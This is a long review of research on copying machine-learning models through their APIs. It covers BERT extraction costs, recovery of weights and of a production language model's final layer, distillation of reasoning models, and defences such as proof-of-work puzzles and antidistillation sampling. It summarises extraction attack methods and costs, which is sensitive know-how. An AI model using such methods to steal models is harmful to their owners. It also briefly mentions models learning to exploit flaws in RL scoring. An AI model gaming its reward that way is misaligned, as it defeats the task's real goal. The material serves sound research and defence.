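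Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, moved from pictures to text. The model's owner and the cloner both started from BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to download, and adapted it to a particular task. The cloner had no examples of the task. It sent the owner's model either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia, scrambled slightly where the task required a pair of inputs.

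| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
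| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not tested | 72.7% |

The scores for finding an answer are out of 100 and measure overlap with the correct wording. Google sold a service for the first task, and Krishna and colleagues estimated the other costs from the prices of similar services.

Some of these copies were better value than others. On the yes-or-no task, always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%, so the $5 copy had learned little. On the first task, a tenth of the queries, costing about $6, gave 89.6% accuracy. The full set gave 91.4%, as did ten times as many queries. A cloner could get most of the original's accuracy cheaply, but extra queries did not close the remaining gap.

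Withholding probabilities made little difference here. On the first task, the Wikipedia copy scored 91.3% when trained on only the chosen category, compared with 91.4% when trained on the probabilities too. In *Knockoff Nets*, the same restriction on a model with 256 categories cut the student's accuracy to 76–84% of the original model's. The likely reason is that probabilities for 256 categories contain much more information than probabilities for two.

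Costs stayed in this range for some later commercial models. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) copied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. The queries cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the study puts the cost of copying at under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because Cohere had built it from a variant of BERT, which was also the copy's starting point. The researchers inferred the link to BERT from a text-processing component that Cohere had published.

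Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries much further. They trained the copy on the original model's answers to a few pictures, plus many other pictures without answers. In a test on photographs of house numbers, a copy made with 250 queries was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. Ordinary training on 4,000 answers gave 94.3%. At $1 per 1,000 queries, those 250 queries would cost 25 cents. However, the cloner also had the 73,257 pictures the owner had trained on, without their labels.

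### What the cloner already has

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that such assumptions explain much of the apparent saving. Building a classifier involves collecting examples, labelling them and training on them. A cloner who already has examples like the owner's still has to do the training, so the owner's model supplies only the labels.

To test this, they gave a cloner part of the owner's training data and trained the same type of student in three ways. One student learned from the original model's full probabilities, another from the categories it chose, and the third from the true labels that people had given the same examples. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, and in the cases tested they improved at about the same speed, so the original's answers were no more useful than ordinary labels.

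The amount of suitable data mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, a clone made with a tenth of the owner's training pictures reached 79.2% accuracy, and one made with half of them reached 92.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original. Adding unrelated pictures helped when the cloner had very little suitable data, but raised accuracy by at most 1.4% when the cloner had half of the training pictures.

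Shafran and colleagues also changed the original models to give consistent but false answers whenever they had low confidence about an input. Unrelated inputs usually produce low confidence, so people cloning image models with unrelated pictures did much worse, in some cases worse than if they had sent none. An owner could use this as a defence, but honest customers with unusual inputs would sometimes get false answers too.

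An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports the same conclusion, even though the original model had trained on a billion Instagram pictures that the cloner could not see. The cloner had 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a public labeled collection. The larger of two student models, trained on all of these pictures with the public labels, put the right category among its top five guesses 93.7% of the time. Training it on the original's answers instead raised this to 94.3%, while the original scored 97.2%. With only a tenth of the pictures, using the original's answers improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

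Experimenters often give the cloner a head start of this kind. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that a third used some of the owner's original data. More recently, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) divided each of its datasets into 60% for the owner, 20% for the cloner and 20% for testing, so the cloner's examples came from the same source as the owner's. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that the *Knockoff Nets* method has another head start, because it begins with a large network that someone else has already trained and published.

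The objection is easy to express in money. Suppose that a builder needs n examples, that a person charges h to label each one, and that the owner's API charges p for an answer. Collecting the examples and training on them cost the same either way, so copying saves

n(h − p)

Amazon's labelling service charged $0.04 per picture, or $2,400 for all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. Image services charged $1–2 per 1,000 pictures, so labelling the same set with the owner's model would cost $60–120. The cloner would save about $2,300 on labelling but nothing on the other costs of building a model.

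A cloner without suitable pictures can generate artificial ones, but one well-known method that does this needs 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues calculate that each query would have to cost less than $0.00012 for the method to be cheaper than labelling by hand. At $1 per 1,000, the queries would cost $20,000, more than eight times as much as hand labelling.

They conclude that the threat from copying is often exaggerated. That is convincing for tasks where anyone can label an example in a second, but less so where labels are expensive. They name medical data as an exception, since a doctor's time costs far more than four cents a picture. Their comparison also covers only classifiers, which output single labels. A language model's answer may be several pages of worked reasoning, which a person could not write for a few cents.

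### Copying without the owner's data

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, accept that earlier work had overstated the savings, and attribute this partly to inefficient methods. Their cloner had no CIFAR-10 pictures and instead sent 100,000 from ImageNet, favouring categories with names similar in meaning to the owner's. The student reached 94.4% accuracy, against 95.0% for the original. In their test with the same original, the artificial-picture method reached only 40.6% with its usual 20 million queries. At $1–2 per 1,000, the 100,000 answers would cost $100–200, still far less than labelling CIFAR-10 by hand.

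This shows that a cloner doesn't need the owner's pictures, but not that any pictures will do, because ImageNet is full of dogs, birds, ships and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 categories. Choosing pictures by category name improved accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points over choosing at random from ImageNet, so most of the benefit came from the large and varied collection of photographs. On a harder task with 100 categories, the student fell further behind, at 72.3% against 77.3%. The method also uses the original's full probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues left tests on commercial services for later work.

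In the 2025 study by Oliynyk and colleagues, the cloner saw only the chosen category, without probabilities. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers in 180 different ways, using between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. Their artificial pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. They report that this worked with fewer queries than the owner had training pictures, and did about as well as earlier artificial-data methods that used a hundred times as many queries. But the generator had learned from a vast number of photographs, so the cloner again benefited from data that someone else had collected.

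In these experiments, more accurate originals were also easier to copy faithfully. Students reproduce an original's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes, so they match an original more often when it makes fewer mistakes. An owner who improves a model may therefore make it easier to imitate as well as more valuable. This result concerns a cloner with good data, and all three originals performed the same task.

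Both replies rely on everyday pictures, which have many public substitutes. The eye-disease classifier in *Knockoff Nets* is a harder case. The original scored 58.1%. A copy trained on the original's answers to the original's own training pictures scored 54.3%, but one trained on its answers to randomly chosen public pictures scored only about 47%. Copying is more attractive for specialised tasks like this because labels are expensive, but these are also the tasks for which a cloner is least likely to have suitable examples.

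### Solving for the weights

All these students only approximate the models they copy. Recovering the weights themselves requires a different approach, which extends the 2016 equation-solving method to neural networks. It relies on a common type of unit that outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged.

A network with one input and one such unit might compute

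f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) + 1

The model's output stays at 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit increase in x. Someone who sees only the outputs can find the bend at 2 and measure the slope of 6. They can't tell how much each of the two weights contributes to that slope, but the split doesn't affect the outputs.

A network with many units has many bends. Across each bend, the change in slope along each input shows the relative sizes of the weights leading into one unit. After finding these for every unit in a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs), the cloner can calculate the output layer by solving linear equations. Jagielski and colleagues used this approach on classifiers of handwritten digits. The table gives fidelity on test pictures, and its costs assume a price of $1 per 1,000 queries.

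| Weights in the original | Queries | Cost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | $150 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | $600 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | $1,200 | 99.98% |
| 400,000, with extra training to repair errors | 4.8 million | $4,800 | 99.31% |

Such a copy is ideal for an attacker to practise on. Jagielski and colleagues altered pictures until they fooled copies made with the extra training step, and all of those pictures also fooled the original.

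Recovering a model's weights is inefficient for cloners who only want an accurate student. It takes about 12 queries per weight at every model size, so the total grows in proportion to the model, whereas the number of queries needed to train an accurate student depends mainly on the difficulty of the task. Jagielski and colleagues point out that they used about as many queries to recover their smallest digit classifier, which has 12,500 weights, as to train a student from the model trained on a billion pictures, which has 193 million.

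At 12 queries per weight, a model with 340 million weights would take about 4.1 billion queries, which would cost $4.1 million at $1 per 1,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model of that size whose final training run cost $61,000 in computing. Even if the method worked on such a model, exact copying would cost 67 times as much as repeating that run.

In practice the method fails on deep networks. With several hidden layers, the bends from all of them appear together, and the cloner has to work out which layer each one belongs to. The cloner also can't choose the inputs to a later layer directly, because those are the outputs of earlier units. Small errors in the first layer produce larger ones in the next. Even with a single hidden layer, about one measurement in 10,000 went wrong, which matters little in a network of 12,500 weights but almost guarantees some errors in a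 network of 400,000. The method also needs very precise outputs, so an owner can defeat it by rounding the probabilities or withholding them.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem as a form of code-breaking and extended the approach to somewhat deeper networks. They recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in about three million queries and under an hour. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about three parts in 100 million on any input, a much stronger result than agreement on a set of test pictures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) sped up the calculations and recovered a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 weights in 98 minutes. Anyone can train a digit classifier of that size on a laptop, so no cloner would pay for an exact copy of one unless the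 exactness itself was useful.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues applied a related idea to commercial language models in 2024. The last layer of a language model converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores for each answer depend on only 1,024 quantities. Once someone has collected 1,024 sufficiently different sets of scores, every further set is a weighted sum of those. The number of sets needed to reach this point is the length of the list, and the scores themselves determine the layer, apart from the choice of coordinates for the internal numbers.

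"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 each. This layer converts the model's internal list of numbers into a score for each possible next token. The attack showed that the list has 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage. It also recovered the length of the list in the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's whole layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

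The price per weight is very low, since the layer from babbage would contain about 100 million numbers with a vocabulary of 50,000. But the last layer is unusually easy to recover, because it is a single linear step whose results the interface reveals almost directly. The earlier layers do nearly all the computation, turning a text into the internal numbers that the last layer takes as input. Someone who has only the last layer therefore can't generate text. Multiplying $2,000 by the number of layers would not give the price of the whole model, because nobody has shown how to recover the other layers this way.

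The cloner gets information about the model's design. The length of the internal list is a clue to the model's size, which OpenAI had not disclosed for these models. A rival might find that useful in planning its own model, but would still have to build and train it.

### Making each answer cost more

If cheap queries make copying cheap, a model's owner could make queries more expensive for cloners. According to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, most published defences instead alter the model's answers or monitor customers' traffic, and cloners can get around many of these defences.

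Dziedzic and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, left the model's answers unchanged but required a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it could read each one. The puzzle only uses up computing time. The owner estimates how much information about the model each customer's queries reveal and sets harder puzzles for customers whose queries reveal more. In the paper's experiments, this increased the computing effort of copying by up to 100 times, while regular users' effort at most doubled.

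The scheme may add only modestly to the cloner's total cost. If an answer normally takes a tenth of a second, roughly what Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon's service, 60,000 queries take 100 minutes. A hundredfold increase in the time per answer raises that to about seven days on one computer, or 100 minutes on 100 rented ones. That could discourage a hobbyist, but the bill would be trivial for a company. The scheme also depends on cloners' queries looking different from those of regular customers. A cloner with data like the owner's, who is best placed to make a good copy, can send queries that look ordinary and so face easier puzzles.

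The puzzles make honest users wait longer and use more electricity. Someone who sends a few queries a day will hardly notice a wait that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but the increase could be a real expense for a business that sends millions, or for an app that has to solve the puzzles on a phone. A customer with unusual but legitimate inputs may also look like a cloner and face harder puzzles.

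## Experiments on training language models from another model's answers

A language model's answer can give a cloner much more to learn from than a classifier's label. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can learn from the teacher's answers. Most start with a base model, which has finished its general training on a huge body of text, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, in this case the teacher's answers.

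### Two results from 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, imitated text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold through its API. They gave it examples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, asked it for more, and collected 52,000 instructions with its answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta base model with 7 billion weights, on this data to produce the Alpaca model took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' replies without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

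Alpaca's near tie for $600 was striking, but the test was easy. It covered everyday requests such as writing emails, and the people who built Alpaca judged the answers. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than the model it copied. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. The $600 did not include the cost of the base model, which Meta had already paid for.

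In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such students were as good as they looked. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. The main collection consisted of conversations people had already posted online, so it required no queries. For a smaller collection, ChatGPT generated 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in a single test, Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia.

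About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The students did much worse on Natural Questions.

| Weights in the base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
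| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Training on the broad collection made the student models worse at recalling facts and did not improve their programming or general knowledge. Training on the targeted collection closed 36% of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and 64% of the larger one's, but only on the kind of question it targeted.

The raters were misled because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original base model also used a list 13% of the time, the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. Training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but is completely wrong. Someone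 who doesn't know the subject can judge little but the style. The researchers had also excluded questions about programming, one of the areas where the students had not improved, because the raters could not check the answers reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge instead of human raters produced the same pattern.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its general training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the general training data, and switching to a larger base model helped the students much more than adding answers did. If their explanation is right, an owner with a strong base model of its own is fairly safe from imitation, while a company that fine-tunes a public base model on private data is more exposed. The cloner still saves some money, because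 the students also picked up ChatGPT's habit of avoiding toxic replies, which is expensive to teach with examples written by people. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple methods to collect answers and that more sophisticated ones might have worked better.

### Students of reasoning models

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out a long series of steps before giving an answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works best for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

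DeepSeek published a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes six student models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, which anyone can download, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on the students. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it needed no permission, but an outsider with the same answers could have done the same.

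The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems that most of these models score higher on than AIME. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model without reasoning training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
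|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
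| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

These students learned much more than style. The smallest scored higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, though far lower on science and programming. The effect of size varied by test. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 and 44 points lower on AIME. The largest student had the best science score but not the best AIME score, which fits the 2023 finding that knowledge comes mostly from the base model.

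Several things had changed since 2023, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects. The base models were better. The answers contained the working as well as the result, and DeepSeek had curated them. There were also many more answers: Epoch AI estimates that 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens come to 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the largest collection in the 2023 study. The tests also measured the skills that most of the examples taught, so the result resembles the successful targeted imitation of 2023 on a much larger scale.

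Guo and colleagues also compared copying with training the small model directly. They put a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without any answers from R1. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for a model of the same size trained on R1's answers, and also scored lower on the other three tests. They conclude that small models may need enormous computing power to learn such skills this way and may still not match one trained on a larger model's answers.

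*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking of the two methods. Across a range of base models trained on mathematics questions, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the teacher usually had 14 billion weights, so it was often not much larger than the students, and they could learn less from it than from R1. For models of up to 3 billion weights, the researchers also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which did better than either method alone.

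### Choosing a teacher

A cloner may learn more from a weaker model than from a stronger one. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes how to build public training data for reasoning models, compared teachers while keeping the other settings the same. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models trained on its answers were on average 1.9% more accurate in programming and 2.6% more accurate in mathematics than models trained on R1's, even though R1 itself outscored QwQ by 9%, 8% and 23% on three difficult tests.

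Imitating another model's answers can also stop improving a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of openly documented models fine-tuned on worked reasoning. When the developers added more reasoning from another model, Qwen3 32B, performance got worse, which they took as a sign that the model had learned nearly all it could by imitation. They made further progress with preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question. The difference between the two answers mattered most, so neither had to be excellent.

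*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a later study, suggests that reasoning students, too, acquire some habits that are more noticeable than useful. It compares two versions of Olmo 3 built from the same base model, one fine-tuned to reason at length and the other to follow instructions. The reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, and the instruction-following version in 1.0%. But self-correction was a much weaker sign of a right answer than what the study calls knowledge alignment, and expressions of uncertainty were associated with wrong answers. This may be partly because models hesitate more over hard questions. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage of training.

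### When distillation beats ordinary training

The R1 experiment compares distillation with reinforcement learning on a finished base model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) study whether a fixed amount of computing is better used to train a new model on ordinary text or on a teacher's predictions. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained each student on the probabilities that its teacher assigned to the possible next tokens at every point in a text.

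They measured quality by the average loss on new text. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of P, its loss on that token is −ln P. A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.2 means 1.6, so lower is better. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens in the ordinary way, the loss is approximately

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. For a student they found

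L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

where N and D now refer to the student and its training. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through the teacher's loss. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is and on how well the student would have done with ordinary training. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder for the same student to imitate. At first the improvement in the teacher outweighs this, but beyond some point it no longer does. That is why a teacher can be too far ahead of its student, a problem that Martens raised and that researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues show that it is a gap in the ability to learn, of which size is only one part.

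Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which costs the student's developer has to pay. Running a model on a token takes roughly 2 calculations per weight, and training on it takes roughly 6. With subscripts S for the student and T for the teacher, the total is approximately

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher and train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact version of this formula because the simple one is inaccurate for small models.

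If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total computing. Distillation is more efficient when a suitable teacher already exists, but only up to a certain amount of computing, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, because a model that learns from enough real text can reach the best result its size allows, while a student is usually limited by its teacher's errors.

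A cloner is in the favourable position, since the owner has paid to train the teacher. The cloner still has to pay for the teacher's answers, though. Running the teacher multiplies the cost of training the student by

1 + N_T/(3·N_S)

so a teacher three times the student's size doubles the bill, and one thirty times its size makes it eleven times as large. An API customer also pays the owner's profit margin on top of the running cost.

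These results apply only loosely to copying through an API, because most cloners fine-tune an existing base model rather than train one from scratch, and many APIs don't return the probabilities that these students learned from. It is probably still true that a developer with little computing power and a good teacher model gains most from distillation, and that the advantage shrinks as the developer's computing power grows.

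### Estimates of the computing saved

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up the difference for companies with about a tenth of the leading laboratories' computing power. It concluded that distillation may let them approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

Epoch compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models that reached the same scores. It found that distillation reduced the general training needed severalfold for GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold for MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to overall ability, so Epoch looked for cases where a model kept most of its abilities across many tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers had also made other improvements, so Epoch treats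 a sixfold saving as the upper limit of what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models could have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Savings from using fewer tokens and fewer weights can be compared directly, because the computing needed for training is proportional to both. Cutting either one to a sixth cuts the computing to a sixth if the other stays the same. However, neither case is a clean experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many weights the mini models have, and Epoch says the evidence only weakly supports its estimate.

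Epoch adds several caveats. Small models lose abilities, and Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Owners can keep their best models private or restrict who uses them. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

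Epoch may understate how relevant its evidence is to copying. It says in a footnote that R1's student models learned from token probabilities, which API customers often can't get. But Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on generated answers, which any customer can do.

In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) at the computer maker Lenovo calculate that creating a distilled model with 8 billion weights takes over 2,000 times less computing than training an ordinary one. They estimate that the general training of Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, while generating R1's answers and fine-tuning a student model on them took 8.5 × 10²⁰.

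The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading. The student model that Wani and colleagues describe is Qwen3-8B with some extra training, so making it from scratch would take the full 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus another 0.05%. The calculation also leaves out the computing used to train R1. Some of the inputs are doubtful too, though the errors partly cancel. Wani and colleagues assume 600 million tokens of answers, while Epoch estimates 4 billion, but they also count all of R1's weights, when R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Correcting both raises the ratio to about 3,500. The ratio reflects how little computing a cloner needs once other companies have provided the base model and the teacher for free, so it doesn't measure how much computing distillation saves.

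### A shrinking share of the work

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation now accounts for less of a finished model's performance than it used to. He says developers use it chiefly near the start of post-training, to introduce a way of reasoning. They need around a million prompts with good answers, and the prompts are often harder to get than the answers. Then they generate and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As developers have spent more on that last stage, the copied answers have contributed a smaller share of the performance. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a field where a competitor is far ahead, such as advanced physics.

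Lambert also doubts that cloners need the newest models. The developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often did better. If a freely downloadable model is as good a teacher as the owner's best one, the cloner can generate answers on its own computers and has no accounts to lose. Copying the closed model is then worth only the extra quality of its answers, which may be little or nothing.

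Lambert's post gives no measurements of distillation's share, so this is an informed judgement. Distillation could still be important even if its share is small. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, students that began with a teacher's answers outperformed models trained only with reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement may come in the later stage but still depend on the earlier one. Epoch and Lambert could both be right, since distillation can reduce the computing a small laboratory needs at one stage several-fold while that stage becomes a smaller part of the whole.

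### Passing the teacher

In the pricing example given earlier, an improved clone earns more than an exact copy, so it matters whether a student can become better than its teacher. Training on the teacher's answers alone rarely achieves this. None of R1's six students matched it on any of the four tests, and Gudibande and colleagues regard the original's ability as a rough upper limit for an imitation. Busbridge and colleagues did find exceptions at small scale, where some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. Their fitted formula does not allow for this, because it adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss.

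To build a model better than the teacher, a cloner normally needs another source of improvement. Reinforcement learning is one, because the program that checks the answers can reward a correct one whether or not the teacher could have found it. But if the model never solves a problem, there are no correct answers to reinforce.

Distillation helps with exactly this. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a student solves a problem in one attempt out of 50. Its first answer is right only 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

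1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Reinforcement learning can find those rare successes and make them common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with two models derived from it, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other distilled from R1. The distilled model did much better than the original however many attempts were allowed, while reinforcement learning helped only on problems that the original could already solve sometimes. Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation enlarged the set of problems a model could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable.

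*Light-R1* (2025) reports that a further 3,000 carefully chosen examples improved every Qwen-based R1 student its researchers tried. They suggest that the new examples taught something missing from DeepSeek's 800,000. They had trouble with reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-weight student, using a recipe that had worked for the 1.5-billion-weight one.

DeepSeek had a similar problem early in its work on R1. Its small models didn't improve meaningfully on AIME under reinforcement learning, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Larger base models did improve. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical, but that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also had trouble applying reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably judge the result and the model may learn to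 exploit flaws in the scoring.

None of these experiments shows a student overtaking a much stronger teacher across a broad range of tasks. They do show that an attempt would involve a capable base model, many problems with checkable answers, and the computing power and staff to train repeatedly. These are S and E in the cloner's sum, and a cloner who can afford them is close to being an independent developer.

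### Making answers less useful to students

An owner can try to make a model's answers less useful for training another model while keeping them useful to customers. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. At most points in an answer, several tokens would be acceptable. The owner uses a small model as a stand-in for the cloner's model and estimates how much each possible token would help it learn. The owner then adjusts the original model's sampling to favour the tokens that would help least. The owner can strengthen this effect, but doing so also makes the original model's answers less accurate.

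Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, point out that earlier tests assumed a naive cloner who trains equally on every answer. A real one can look at the answers and concentrate on the good ones. They describe the contest as a minimax game, in which each side does its best against the other:

min over R, max over M, of the average of v(x, y)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and v is how much that answer helps a student. R is the model the owner releases, which can differ from the original only by a limited amount because customers still have to find it useful. M is the mixture of answers the cloner trains on. It can also differ from what the owner released only by a limited amount, because the cloner can change how often each answer appears but can't invent new ones. The owner chooses R to minimize the average, knowing that the cloner will choose M to maximize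 it.

The cloner does best by multiplying the weight of each answer by exp(ηv), and the owner does best by multiplying its probability by exp(−λv), where v is the answer's value and η and λ measure how strongly each side reacts. For example, if η is 2 and two equally common answers have values of 1 and 0, the cloner puts 88% of the weight on the first. Antidistillation sampling approximately follows the owner's formula.

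Allouah and colleagues also derived Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation than antidistillation sampling. It treats an answer as valuable to a student when the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the stand-in does, and it combines the two models' probabilities to make such answers rarer. If the teacher gives two possible tokens 80% and 20%, and the stand-in gives them 40% and 60%, combining them with equal weight gives about 62% and 38%. This only requires running both models, whereas antidistillation sampling requires estimating how each token would affect the stand-in's training.

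They tested both defences with a 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers as the teacher and a 3-billion-weight Llama model as the student. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and on the harder MATH collection. The adaptive student gave more weight to answers that would improve its performance on the task.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Naive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
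|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 × |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 × |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 × |
| MATH | none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 × |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 × |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 × |

Adapting to antidistillation sampling raised the student's accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH by about 50% relative to the naive student. Against Product-of-Experts, the gain was 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Adapting helps partly because some of the altered answers are visibly bad. In one, the teacher starts to reason about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. But filtering out bad answers alone helped the student less than reweighting did.

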